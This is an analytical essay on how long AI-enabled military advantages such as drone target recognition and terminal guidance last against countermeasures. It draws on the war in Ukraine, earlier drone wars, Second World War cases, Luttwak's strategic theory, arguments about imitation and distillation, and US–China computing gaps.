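# How long military advantages from AI last: measures, countermeasures and the pace of adaptation

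## How a military advantage is lost

The advantage an army gains from a new weapon or sensor usually shrinks once the enemy has had time to respond. Armies now field weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), above all software that finds vehicles and soldiers in camera images. If such a weapon works well on its first day in battle, how long will it keep doing so?

Military writers call a new weapon, sensor or tactic a measure, and whatever the other side does to defeat it a countermeasure. RAND's *Taking the Measure of AI and National Security* (2023), a commentary from an American research organisation, describes the interplay of the two as "the continuous evolution of defensive and offensive capabilities". The window of advantage is the time between the first use of a measure and the point when the other side has widely fielded a countermeasure. Fielding has to be wide because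 a single working jammer on a test range doesn't protect troops at the front. An adaptation cycle consists of noticing a change by the enemy, working out a response and fielding it. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, cites analysts' estimates that each cycle in the war in Ukraine takes just a few weeks.

### What the AI does in these weapons

A target recogniser is software trained on example images to find and label military objects. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington institute CSIS, breaks the software's work into steps. The software detects an object of interest, classifies it (as a vehicle, a person or a building) and tracks its movement. Ukrainian systems once did this at 300 metres, but by the time of the study they averaged about a kilometre in combat.

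Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target without a pilot's signal. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, puts that stretch at several hundred metres. The software exists mainly because jamming disrupts the radio link between pilot and drone. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away can lose the pilot's signal and still reach its target. CSIS reports that terminal guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The CSIS study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, so the upper figures deserve some caution.

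A countermeasure may work against target recognition but not against guidance, or the reverse. In many Ukrainian drones, a human pilot picks the target and the software only follows the marked patch of the picture. Disguising a truck so that recognition software takes it for a haystack doesn't help if the pilot has already seen the truck.

AI also supports decisions away from the weapon itself. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a model that uses past attacks and the weather to predict which types of drone will strike which areas and when. It also describes a second tool, still in trials, that ranks artillery plans. An enemy can spoil such a forecast by changing its habits, without building anything.

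Most of this software is built by training a neural network on examples, not by writing rules for what a tank looks like. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect images, people mark the tanks in them, and the network makes a prediction for each image. The training procedure compares the predictions with the human labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the engineers freeze the numbers and copy them as a file onto the weapon's chip. To retrain the network, they repeat the process with new examples and send the new file to the weapons that use it. What the network can recognise depends on its training examples, so it may miss a truck unlike any of them, which is why a disguise can work.

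The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that models for specific, predictable jobs such as target locking need little processing power or memory, so they fit on a cheap drone. Training them, however, can take a lot of data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes a training set of 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield, with new ones arriving constantly. The ministry says the resulting system finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in reconnaissance video, taking 2.2 seconds for each item. By that figure, it misses 30 percent before the enemy tries any countermeasures, and would still miss that much if it kept working as well as on the first day.

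### Four ways an edge ends

The enemy may counter the weapon technically, with a device or material that stops it from working. *Why Military Superiority Is Always a Snapshot, Never a Destination* (Laird, 2026) gives the example of networked sensors, which opponents countered with jamming and decoys (cheap objects made to look like real targets). Someone has to design and manufacture such countermeasures.

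The enemy may instead avoid the weapon by changing tactics. Trench Art's *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War* reports that Russian regiments in late 2025 attacked mostly on foot, hoping that scattered infantry would escape the small explosive drones. The drones still fly as well as before, but they have poorer targets. A change of tactics can come quickly because orders are enough to start it, but men on foot are slow and carry little.

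A military loses its lead when an adversary copies its weapon, even if the weapon still works as well as it did at first. CSIS found that an adversary can replicate drone hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the AI software slows copying considerably. This protection may be limited, because the same study reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source computer vision models, which Russian engineers can also download. Encryption protects the finished software and the battlefield data used to train it, but the general method is public.

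Finally, a weapon can become irrelevant without being defeated if something else removes the problem it was built to solve. Terminal guidance is valuable because jammers cut the pilot's radio link. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to cut, so an army with enough of these drones has much less need of terminal guidance at ranges the cable can reach.

A drop in strikes does not by itself show which of these has happened, and each requires a different response. New training images may help against a decoy, but they do nothing about infantry who have stopped riding in vehicles.

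### Adding up the window

For a technical counter, a simple sum gives the length of the window:

window = time to notice + time to diagnose + time to develop a response + time to field it widely

The time each stage of a countermeasure takes varies a good deal from case to case. In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Allied scientists had already pieced together its design from spies' reports and prisoners' descriptions, and had finished most of their calculations and tests on a towed noisemaker, so when the torpedo entered service they only had to get the noisemaker to the escorts. The torpedo sank a few destroyers before they did, but it hit no escort that towed the noisemaker as instructed.

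According to CSIS, staff at the American drone maker Skydio had warned that an older model's fixed radio frequencies would leave it open to jamming, and Russian forces jammed it in 2022. Skydio noticed and diagnosed the problem almost immediately, but building the lessons into a new model took more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024.

An invented example shows how the terms combine. A defender runs 4,000 supply trucks near the front and loses about ten a week to all causes. An attacker then fields a drone with a target recogniser, and losses rise to sixteen a week.

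Losing 16 trucks in one week could be bad luck, because a random weekly count that averages 10 is often off by three or more. After three weeks the defender has lost 48 trucks where it expected to lose 30. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so it takes the defender three weeks to notice the change. It spends two more weeks ruling out spies and better pilots, until a wreck with a camera and a small computer points to the cause. Engineers then need three weeks to find a frame and fabric screen that hides a truck's outline from the captured software. Workshops can fit 400 trucks a week, so the whole fleet takes another ten weeks, which brings the window to eighteen weeks.

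Software could help the defender with the early terms, such as by sifting loss reports for patterns or testing hundreds of screen designs in simulation, but not with sewing fabric or bolting frames to trucks. The attacker can respond to the screens by retraining. The table gives invented but plausible times, in weeks.

| Term | Defender, without software | Defender, with software | Attacker's reply by retraining |
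|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Diagnose | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Develop | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Field widely | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 5 |

Software cuts the time the defender needs for noticing, diagnosis and design from eight weeks to four, but this shortens the window by less than a quarter. Even if those three steps took no time, the defender would still wait ten weeks for its screens. Doubling the output of the workshops would save five weeks, more than the software saves.

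The attacker, by contrast, responds with a software file. If it begins its five-week cycle when the first screened trucks appear, which in the slower case is the end of week eight, it has a new model in service by week thirteen. The screens then start to fail when the defender has fitted them to only 2,000 of its 4,000 trucks.

That result depends on generous assumptions. The attacker has to spot the screens in its video within a week, when at most one truck in ten carries one, and collect enough pictures of them. A camera must also still be able to distinguish the screened truck from its surroundings. If it can't, the attacker needs a new sensor, and the speed of its response then depends on its own factories. CSIS reports that one Ukrainian firm's recognition module is about the size of a bar of soap, yet fitting it to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month.

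Fielding also takes time because people need training, which software can shorten. CSIS found that soldiers learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual piloting required extensive flight hours. Software does not offer the same savings for drivers who must learn to move at night and in small groups.

Physical countermeasures can take a long time to spread. Ukraine hangs nets over roads near the front to stop Russian drones. *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) set a goal of 4,000 kilometres by the end of the year. In mid-November, *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (news agency УНН, 2026) reported just over 2,200 kilometres since April 2025, or a little over 110 kilometres a month. The two figures may not cover the same builders,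 but on either count the slow part was installing the nets, not designing them.

### What a countered weapon is still worth

A weapon often keeps some value after the enemy fields a counter, because the enemy has to keep paying for that counter. The calculation leaves out this remaining value because it treats the advantage as either intact or gone.

The truck example illustrates this with numbers, leaving retraining aside. Without screens, the defender loses six extra trucks a week to the drones. Suppose that screens cut this to one, but that their weight and upkeep use up the carrying capacity of two more. The defender should fit the screens, because its total loss falls from six trucks to three, but the attacker's drones still have half their original effect.

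The attacker does not need to hunt every week. If it hunts in a fraction p of the weeks, and the defender cannot tell which, an unscreened fleet loses an average of 6p trucks a week and a screened fleet loses the equivalent of 2 + p. When p is 0.4, the defender loses the equivalent of 2.4 trucks a week whether or not it screens the fleet. The attacker therefore gets four-fifths of the effect of constant hunting by hunting two weeks in five, and can use its drones for other work in the other three.

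*Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* (Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker, 2024) calls this kind of effect virtual attrition. An attack, or the prospect of one, leads the enemy to act in ways that reduce the combat power it can use. In 1999, for example, NATO aircraft failed to destroy many of Serbia's mobile missile launchers, but the Serbs kept the launchers hidden and their radars off, and NATO hit its targets with minimal losses.

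Clark writes in *“Virtual Attrition” and Victory in Maritime Warfare* that in the Vietnam War, the Soviet-built SA-2 missile had less than a 10 percent chance of killing an American aircraft. But by 1968, half the aircraft in American strike formations were there for electronic warfare or defence against enemy aircraft, and Clark concludes that the missile had in effect halved the bombing force. This probably overstates the missile's effect. By Clark's own account, the Americans already used fighter escorts against enemy interceptors before the SA-2 arrived, so some of those aircraft would have been there anyway.

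The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) published a study with a similar claim, that the American B-1 bomber pushed the Soviet Union to spend on air defence at the expense of offensive forces. It is hard to know how much of that money Moscow would have spent anyway. Montgomery, Sharp, Hacker and Clark all wrote for the same institute, so these cases are not independent support for the idea.

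Montgomery and colleagues also argue that expensive, high-performance weapons impose such costs better than cheap ones, which an enemy can more easily detect and defeat. The road nets are evidence against this, because Ukraine is installing them to stop small, cheap drones. *Ukraine plans to equip 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (Muravskyi, 2026) reports that the 2026 programme alone received an extra 1.6 billion hryvnias, or about $37 million. That is small for a war budget, but it does not include labour, and Ukraine cannot safely take the nets down while Russia still has drones to send.

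## The view that every new weapon is soon countered

Ukraine has hung more than 2,000 kilometres of nets over its roads because Russian drones did considerable harm. The American strategist Edward Luttwak built a general theory on such reactions in *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987). He argued that the more damage a weapon does, the more effort the enemy puts into defeating it, so a very effective weapon can lose its value sooner than a mediocre one.

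This view rests on a wider claim that common sense misleads in war because the enemy can anticipate it. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of Luttwak's book for Reason, Steven Postrel, who taught business strategy, retells its example of a general choosing between two roads. The paved road is faster, so the defender blocks it, and the rocky one becomes the better route. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, a reader's notes on the book, quotes Luttwak's conclusion that in strategy "a course of action cannot persist indefinitely".

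A weaker weapon could do more harm than a stronger one because it takes longer to notice. The defender in the earlier example normally loses ten trucks a week. A drone that destroys six more a week stands out from chance after three weeks, when it has destroyed 18. A drone that destroys only two more a week takes 27 weeks to stand out as clearly, because random variation hides small effects for much longer. By then it has destroyed 54 trucks, three times as many as the stronger drone had when the defender noticed it. In a two-month war, however, the stronger drone does far more damage, because the defender has barely begun to fit its screens when the war ends.

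According to another review, Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace*, Luttwak thought that highly specialised weapons cope badly with broad countermeasures, and that uniform equipment gives a whole force the same weaknesses. Both points apply to target-recognition software, which does one job and may be identical on every drone in a batch, so a disguise that fools one drone will probably fool the rest. Luttwak's remedy was to develop some second-best equipment alongside the best.

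An enemy can also defeat a weapon without interfering with the device itself. In the 1980s, many proposals for defending Western Europe relied on infantry with cheap guided missiles to stop Soviet tanks. Luttwak replied that Soviet commanders would choose where to attack and mass their tanks there, leaving most of the missile teams far from the fighting. In *Strategy*, a talk on the same theme, Luttwak (2002) imagined an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat. The effect, he said, would be "no more tanks", and the weapon would have nothing left to hit. But an enemy that gives up its tanks also loses the capabilities they provided, so its opponent still gains a good deal.

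### What a countermeasure leaves behind

Philip Morse, a physicist, and George Kimball, a chemist, worked on contests between measures and countermeasures for the US Navy during the Second World War. In *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), they found such contests in nearly every aspect of the war. They also concluded that a countermeasure rarely works well enough, or spreads widely enough, to justify abandoning the weapon.

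Their main example is the radar that Allied aircraft used to find German submarines on the surface. In the summer of 1942 the German navy hurriedly introduced a receiver that warned crews of radar signals. It worked, but in early 1943 the Allies brought in radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which the receiver couldn't pick up. As more submarines were sunk, the Germans suspected an infrared detector and experimented with special paints. Then they blamed radiation from their own receiver and banned it. The German air force captured one of the new radars in March 1943, but the news took six months to reach the navy. Effective receivers entered service only in April 1944.

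The advantage therefore lasted more than a year, and the Germans spent much of that time trying to work out what they were facing. The Allies nearly ended it themselves in December 1943, when several squadrons responded to reports of the new receiver by switching off their radars, although the receiver was still doing the Germans little good. Morse and Kimball estimate that switching off made the aircraft two or three times less effective.

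To avoid this mistake, they recommend using the old and new tactics side by side and comparing the results. If the odds are better than about nine to one in favour of one tactic, a commander should use it ten times as often as the other. The commander should still use the other occasionally, because the enemy may change again.

In some cases a measure and its countermeasure should both stay in use permanently. Suppose the countermeasure helps when the enemy uses the measure, such as a new weapon, but is a burden otherwise. If either side always makes the same choice, the other can exploit that, so each does best to choose at random in fixed proportions. In one of Morse and Kimball's worked examples, the enemy should use its measure a quarter of the time and the defender should use its countermeasure half the time.

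Postrel, in Reason, criticises Luttwak for missing equilibria in which the reversals stop. The two generals could each choose a road at random, using odds that neither would want to change even after learning the other's. A weapon with a known counter could stay in use for decades, with its advantage reduced rather than turned into a disadvantage.

### Hiders and finders in three drone wars

More recent evidence for the view comes from air warfare. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues examined three wars in which many observers had credited drones with the victory.

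Their theory adapts the political scientist Stephen Biddle's work on land warfare. Shortly before the First World War, guns began to fire so quickly and accurately that troops could no longer cross open ground in the old way. Armies responded with what Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out and move in small independent groups, while other weapons fire at the enemy to keep them under cover. Commanders defend in depth and hold back reserves. Biddle argues that these skills sharply reduce an army's vulnerability even to twenty-first-century weapons and sensors, and that mastery of them explains who wins modern land wars.

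Calcara and colleagues argue that a second jump in firepower began in the 1960s, when better sensors and guided missiles made the air as deadly as open ground had become. The American general William DePuy described the new conditions as "what we see we can hit; what we hit we can kill". The result was a hider-finder competition between aircraft and air defences. An aircraft has no trench to shelter in and stands out on radar against an empty sky, but a defender's radar also gives away its position when it sends out signals. For both sides, technology matters more than in Biddle's account of land warfare, though skill still counts.

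The researchers predicted that if drones had transformed war, drones would get through air defences with few losses, strengthen the weaker side or make close combat unnecessary. If the hider-finder theory was right, losses would instead depend on the relative skill and equipment of the two sides, stronger forces would make more use of drones, and soldiers would still have to fight at close range.

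Each war allowed a different comparison. In Libya, two fairly weak sides received varying amounts of foreign help, so the researchers could see what effect changes in that help had. In Syria, several foreign powers intervened with forces far stronger than the local ones. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan was clearly stronger than Armenia. All three wars were widely seen as triumphs for drones, which made them hard tests for a theory sceptical of drones' effects.

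In Libya, the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020 while fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, which had Russian-made air defences. Twelve new Turkish drones, delivered in the middle of 2019, lasted only a few months. The balance shifted that November, when Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles and a powerful jammer that blinded Haftar's radars. Haftar's crews countered in May 2020 by switching off their radars and aiming with optical sensors. They shot down several Turkish drones, but too late to affect the campaign.

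The Syrian army used a simpler counter during the battle for Idlib in early 2020. Turkish forces had been hacking Syrian soldiers' phones to locate them, jamming air defences, and striking with drones and artillery. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrian army stopped using mobile phones and put its messages on paper.

Azerbaijan won its 44-day war in the autumn of 2020 partly by sending old Antonov biplanes, converted to fly by remote control, towards Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the planes, Azerbaijan could see where to strike with missiles and explosive drones. In the opening phase, drones destroyed around 60 air defence systems. Russian jammers and more modern missiles later brought down some drones, but these defences were too few and arrived too late. The decisive battle, for the town of Shusha, was nevertheless a street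 fight. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces reached the town after a five-day march through forests and ravines, and fog kept the drones out of the fighting.

In all three wars, someone found at least a partial counter within weeks or months, but in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh it came too late to help the side that needed it. Even if every new weapon is soon countered, a side can lose the war before the counter arrives.

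The theory also makes it easy to explain results after the fact, since a drone's failure can be attributed to good air defences and its success to the attacker's skill. The prediction about losses is a stricter test, because it would have failed if drones had survived equally well against strong and weak defences, which they did not. The evidence comes largely from press reports and other open sources, which the researchers admit may contain errors. These cases also involve drones with human operators, so they provide little evidence of how long an enemy would need to fool a target recogniser.

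### Whether AI helps the hider

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) argue in a RAND study that AI may help those who hide and deceive more than those who try to find them, even though it can search far more images than people can. The study examines how AI could reshape four competitions in future warfare: hiding against finding, quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

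False alarms are one reason this view could be right. Suppose an area holds 100 missile launchers and 100,000 other objects. A recogniser finds 70 percent of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other objects for a launcher. It reports 70 real launchers and 100 false ones, so about 41 percent of its reports are correct. The defender then sets out 900 decoys that the software can't tell from launchers. It reports 70 percent of these too, which adds 630 false reports and lowers the share of correct ones to about 9 percent. The recogniser still finds the same 70 launchers, but an attacker who strikes every report now uses about eleven weapons for each real launcher, up from fewer than three.

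AI could make decoys more convincing by controlling their movements and radio traffic. It could also help the side searching for targets compare camera images with heat and radar readings, so that a decoy has to deceive several sensors at once. Which effect is larger probably depends on what a good decoy costs. The RAND study is a preliminary assessment, and its forecast is much less well supported than the evidence from the three wars.

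ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a scenario from the study in which 950 cheap drones defeat an opponent's better ones. The calculation uses a First World War model that gives great weight to numbers. In its usual form, doubling the number of weapons is worth as much as making each one four times as effective. If armies do send drones in such numbers, a defender needs large numbers of countermeasures too.

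### The small drones

In the companion article *Will the Drone Always Get Through*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) considered only armed drones with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms. They left out the smallest drones because they judged that short range and light payloads limit such drones to tactical effects at most. The study of the three wars concentrates on the same heavy class.

In Ukraine, small drones now cause most of the casualties at the front. Ukrainian officials and Western analysts have often put their share at 70 to 80 percent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Nobody can properly check these estimates during the war, and the drones' share can also rise because artillery is short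 of shells. Still, drones cause most of the losses in Europe's largest war since 1945, which makes them hard to dismiss as merely tactical.

A defender of the hider-finder theory can reply that the front has nevertheless moved little. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Troops on both sides have scattered and hidden, much as Biddle's modern system would suggest, and neither army has found a way to break through with drones.

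That is a good reply to anyone who thinks drones favour the attacker, but a static front doesn't show that the two armies have countered them, because drones may be one reason it is static. In Luttwak's example, Soviet tanks could mass against a thin line of missile teams because the other teams were too far away to help. Drone crews can watch vehicles gather and strike them from ten kilometres away or more. Dispersal saves lives, but it also makes a large attack very difficult, which is a serious drawback for a countermeasure.

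### A version that could be wrong

People disagree about how quickly weapons are countered partly because they differ on what counts as one weapon. A jammer may defeat one drone's radio within weeks, while small drones as a class remain deadly three years after both armies began using them in large numbers. Estimates of how long the advantage lasts are therefore shorter when they are based on the radio than when they are based on casualties.

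The claim that the enemy counters every weapon is also impossible to refute if it has no deadline, because whenever a weapon still works, a believer can say that the counter is on its way. The claim also leaves open how much a countermeasure must achieve, so even a feeble one can count. In the passage that Warbird Forum quotes, Luttwak allows a further exception: a course of action tends to become its opposite unless an outside change in the two sides' circumstances outweighs the logic of strategy.

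One testable version of the view is that a capable enemy's response cuts a weapon's net effect to less than half its peak within a year of the weapon's first large-scale use against that enemy, and that updates to the weapon do not restore the effect. The net effect includes what the enemy loses by responding, such as the carrying capacity that trucks lose when fitted with heavy screens. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but they have to be set before looking at the cases.

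The German acoustic torpedo fits this version of the claim because the towed noisemaker countered it. Turkey's phone tracking in Idlib probably fits as well. Allied airborne radar does not, because the 10-centimetre sets restored its value for more than a year. Stealth aircraft are probably another exception. Paint that hides a truck from recognition software would support the claim only if it still worked after the attacker had retrained the software.

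One clear exception is enough to refute the claim that every new weapon is soon countered. The weaker claim that most are could still be true, but these cases are too few to establish it, and writers tend to remember the contests in which a countermeasure made a dramatic difference.

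## The view that complex systems keep their edge

An enemy that can't jam a weapon or hide from it may still try to build its own. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that this has become much harder over the past century. They also worked on the study of drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

The Gillis reject the idea, known as the advantage of backwardness, that a latecomer can let the leading country pay for the research and the mistakes, then copy what worked in less time and for less money. They accept that this was broadly true around 1900. But it works only if the latecomer's industry can produce the weapons and the leader's know-how spreads easily, and they think neither condition holds for today's most advanced weapons.

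### Why stolen plans are not enough

A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of parts, and one of the 2010s had about 300,000. Any two parts may interfere with each other, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts. With 300 parts there are about 45,000 pairs, and with 300,000 there are 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

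Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully write down. A drawing shows the shape of a part but not why the first three versions failed. Even the United States has lost such knowledge, as it did with Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads that it had produced in the 1980s. When it needed to make Fogbank again, it had few records, and almost all the experienced staff had left. The work took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

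An imitator also needs the right factories. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to making a reliable aircraft engine within a year. During the Cold War, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to copy them. In the early 1980s the Soviets solved that problem by buying machines from a Toshiba subsidiary, in breach of Western export rules.

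The Gillis test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a fast, heavily gunned battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building battleships, and its navy chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, resisted costlier ships. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, and its armour steel was better than Britain's.

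China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more outside help. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also got hold of a crashed American F-117 stealth aircraft, bought Russian engines and recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. The J-20 had weaker engines than the F-22, and its shape made it easier for radar to detect from the side and rear.

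The difficulty of copying can explain only part of the twelve-year gap, because the American programme began more than a decade before the Chinese one. Each country needed about twenty years from the start of its programme to the first aircraft in service. The comparison therefore shows that theft saved China little or no time, which counts against the advantage of backwardness, but it doesn't show that complexity added twelve years.

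The evidence also ends in 2018. China has since built hundreds of J-20s and, in December 2024, flew two new tailless combat aircraft. Outsiders can't judge their software or their visibility to radar from photographs, but the Gillis' account of China's troubles is probably out of date.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military affairs, made a different objection in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The Dreadnought rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth came out of cutting-edge research. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel to the battleship, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. If so, the two cases differ in the kind of invention as well as the period. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China also lagged in jet engines and aerospace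 software, so its trouble was not limited to stealth.

Farley's distinction matters for AI weapons because many of them are assembled from existing parts. A small drone with terminal guidance combines a commercial camera, a small computer and software that often builds on published models. In this respect, it is more like the Dreadnought than the F-22.

### The argument applied to AI

The Gillis wrote only briefly about AI. They expected that countries would need heavy investment across many disciplines and much trial and error before they could build it into weapons, and that imitation would keep getting harder. Their argument, extended to the present, implies that the lasting asset is the combination of computing power, combat data, experienced engineers and working links to sensors and weapons, rather than any single model.

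An invented example shows why a rival with an equally good AI model might still lag. For a drone force to destroy a vehicle, a sensor has to find it, software has to identify it, the report has to reach a drone crew in time, and the drone has to hit. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the force destroys about 66 of every 100 vehicles. If a rival has the same software and equally good sensors, but only 60 percent of its reports arrive in time and only 70 percent of its drones hit, it destroys about 34 of every 100.

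Even with a good model, the other steps in adopting AI are difficult. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the American forces' adoption of AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) says whole countries can have a similar problem, inventing a great deal but spreading their inventions poorly. It adds that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge of the place they came from.

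The argument applies less well to software. The Gillis count software among the hardest parts of a modern fighter, and the F-35 has 5.6 million lines of code, but that code is of little use without an F-35. A target recogniser takes in pictures and gives out labels, so anyone who steals the file and gets past its encryption has a finished product, whereas someone who steals aircraft blueprints still has to build the aircraft. The thief will lack the engineers' tacit knowledge, however, and will need it to build the next version.

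### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also copy much of what a model does without stealing the file. In distillation, they ask a strong model many questions, record its answers and train their own model to give similar ones.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a huge scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, from American models. The companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries to get round the American developers' restrictions.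 The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and said that it had significantly cut their development time and costs.

The agencies gave few details that outsiders could check, and one of their dates looks wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

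China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common practice. It said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and it promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Chen and Li complained in the same state newspaper that the agencies had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

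The two governments disagree about whether the six companies did anything wrong, but both treat distillation as effective. It is less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), an unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

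Chinese military researchers also use it. For *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found researchers training defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. But the advisory is about general models that answer questions and write code. Such a model can help an army's staff and programmers, but copying it doesn't by itself make a drone better at spotting trucks.

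Distillation also requires the ability to query the model, so a military model on a closed network is much safer than one that anyone can use for a monthly fee. A captured drone may be an exception. If its software still runs, engineers could show it thousands of pictures, record what it identifies and train their own recogniser on the results, without breaking the encryption.

### Months, not decades

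For many purposes a rival can skip distillation and use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, wrote in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that these models trail the best by only three months, and that state-of-the-art capabilities can run on consumer hardware within a year.

Dotterrer calls the cause "idea fluidity". The physics of the atom bomb has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built one, because governments can control enriched uranium. AI researchers publish their methods, and the chips are commercial products. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. DeepSeek combined techniques from Western research with its own work to build a model on limited hardware. The model, released in January 2025, rivalled the best American ones, and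 other Chinese companies built on it within months.

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States once had a long lead in stealth and precision-guided weapons but will not have one in drones or AI. He writes that China's military would have models as capable as the American ones within months. He also cites Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the technological gap between the two sides averaged less than three years. Like Dotterrer, he puts the lag of open-weight models at three months, citing an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Dotterrer's figure probably comes from the same estimate, so the two essays are not independent evidence for it.

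Part of Scharre's evidence supports the Gillis, even though it concerns cheap drones, which need no special technology. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The Pentagon also set up a programme to get cheap autonomous systems to its forces by the thousand within a short time, but it delivered just hundreds. The United States has the designs but lacks the suppliers and the habit of building cheaply, and it is reluctant to depend on Chinese parts. It also lacks Ukraine's urgency, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that an organisation's ability to produce something can be hard to copy even when the product is simple.

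### The computing gap

Computing power looks like the most secure part of the American lead. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the site's computers could use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales and arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

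That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none that Cottier and Bye examined comes close to Colossus 2. The comparison covers individual sites and leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The gap is also large on a wider measure. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei produces have roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Money alone won't close the gap quickly. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first working AI building to June 2025. The same source projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has now. Chinese chips also come with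 unreliable, poorly documented software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and good chip software takes years of fixes.

China may be able to buy the equipment it lacks, though, as the Soviet Union did for its propellers. In January 2026 the US government approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but by April none had arrived, according to Scharre. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million of these chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

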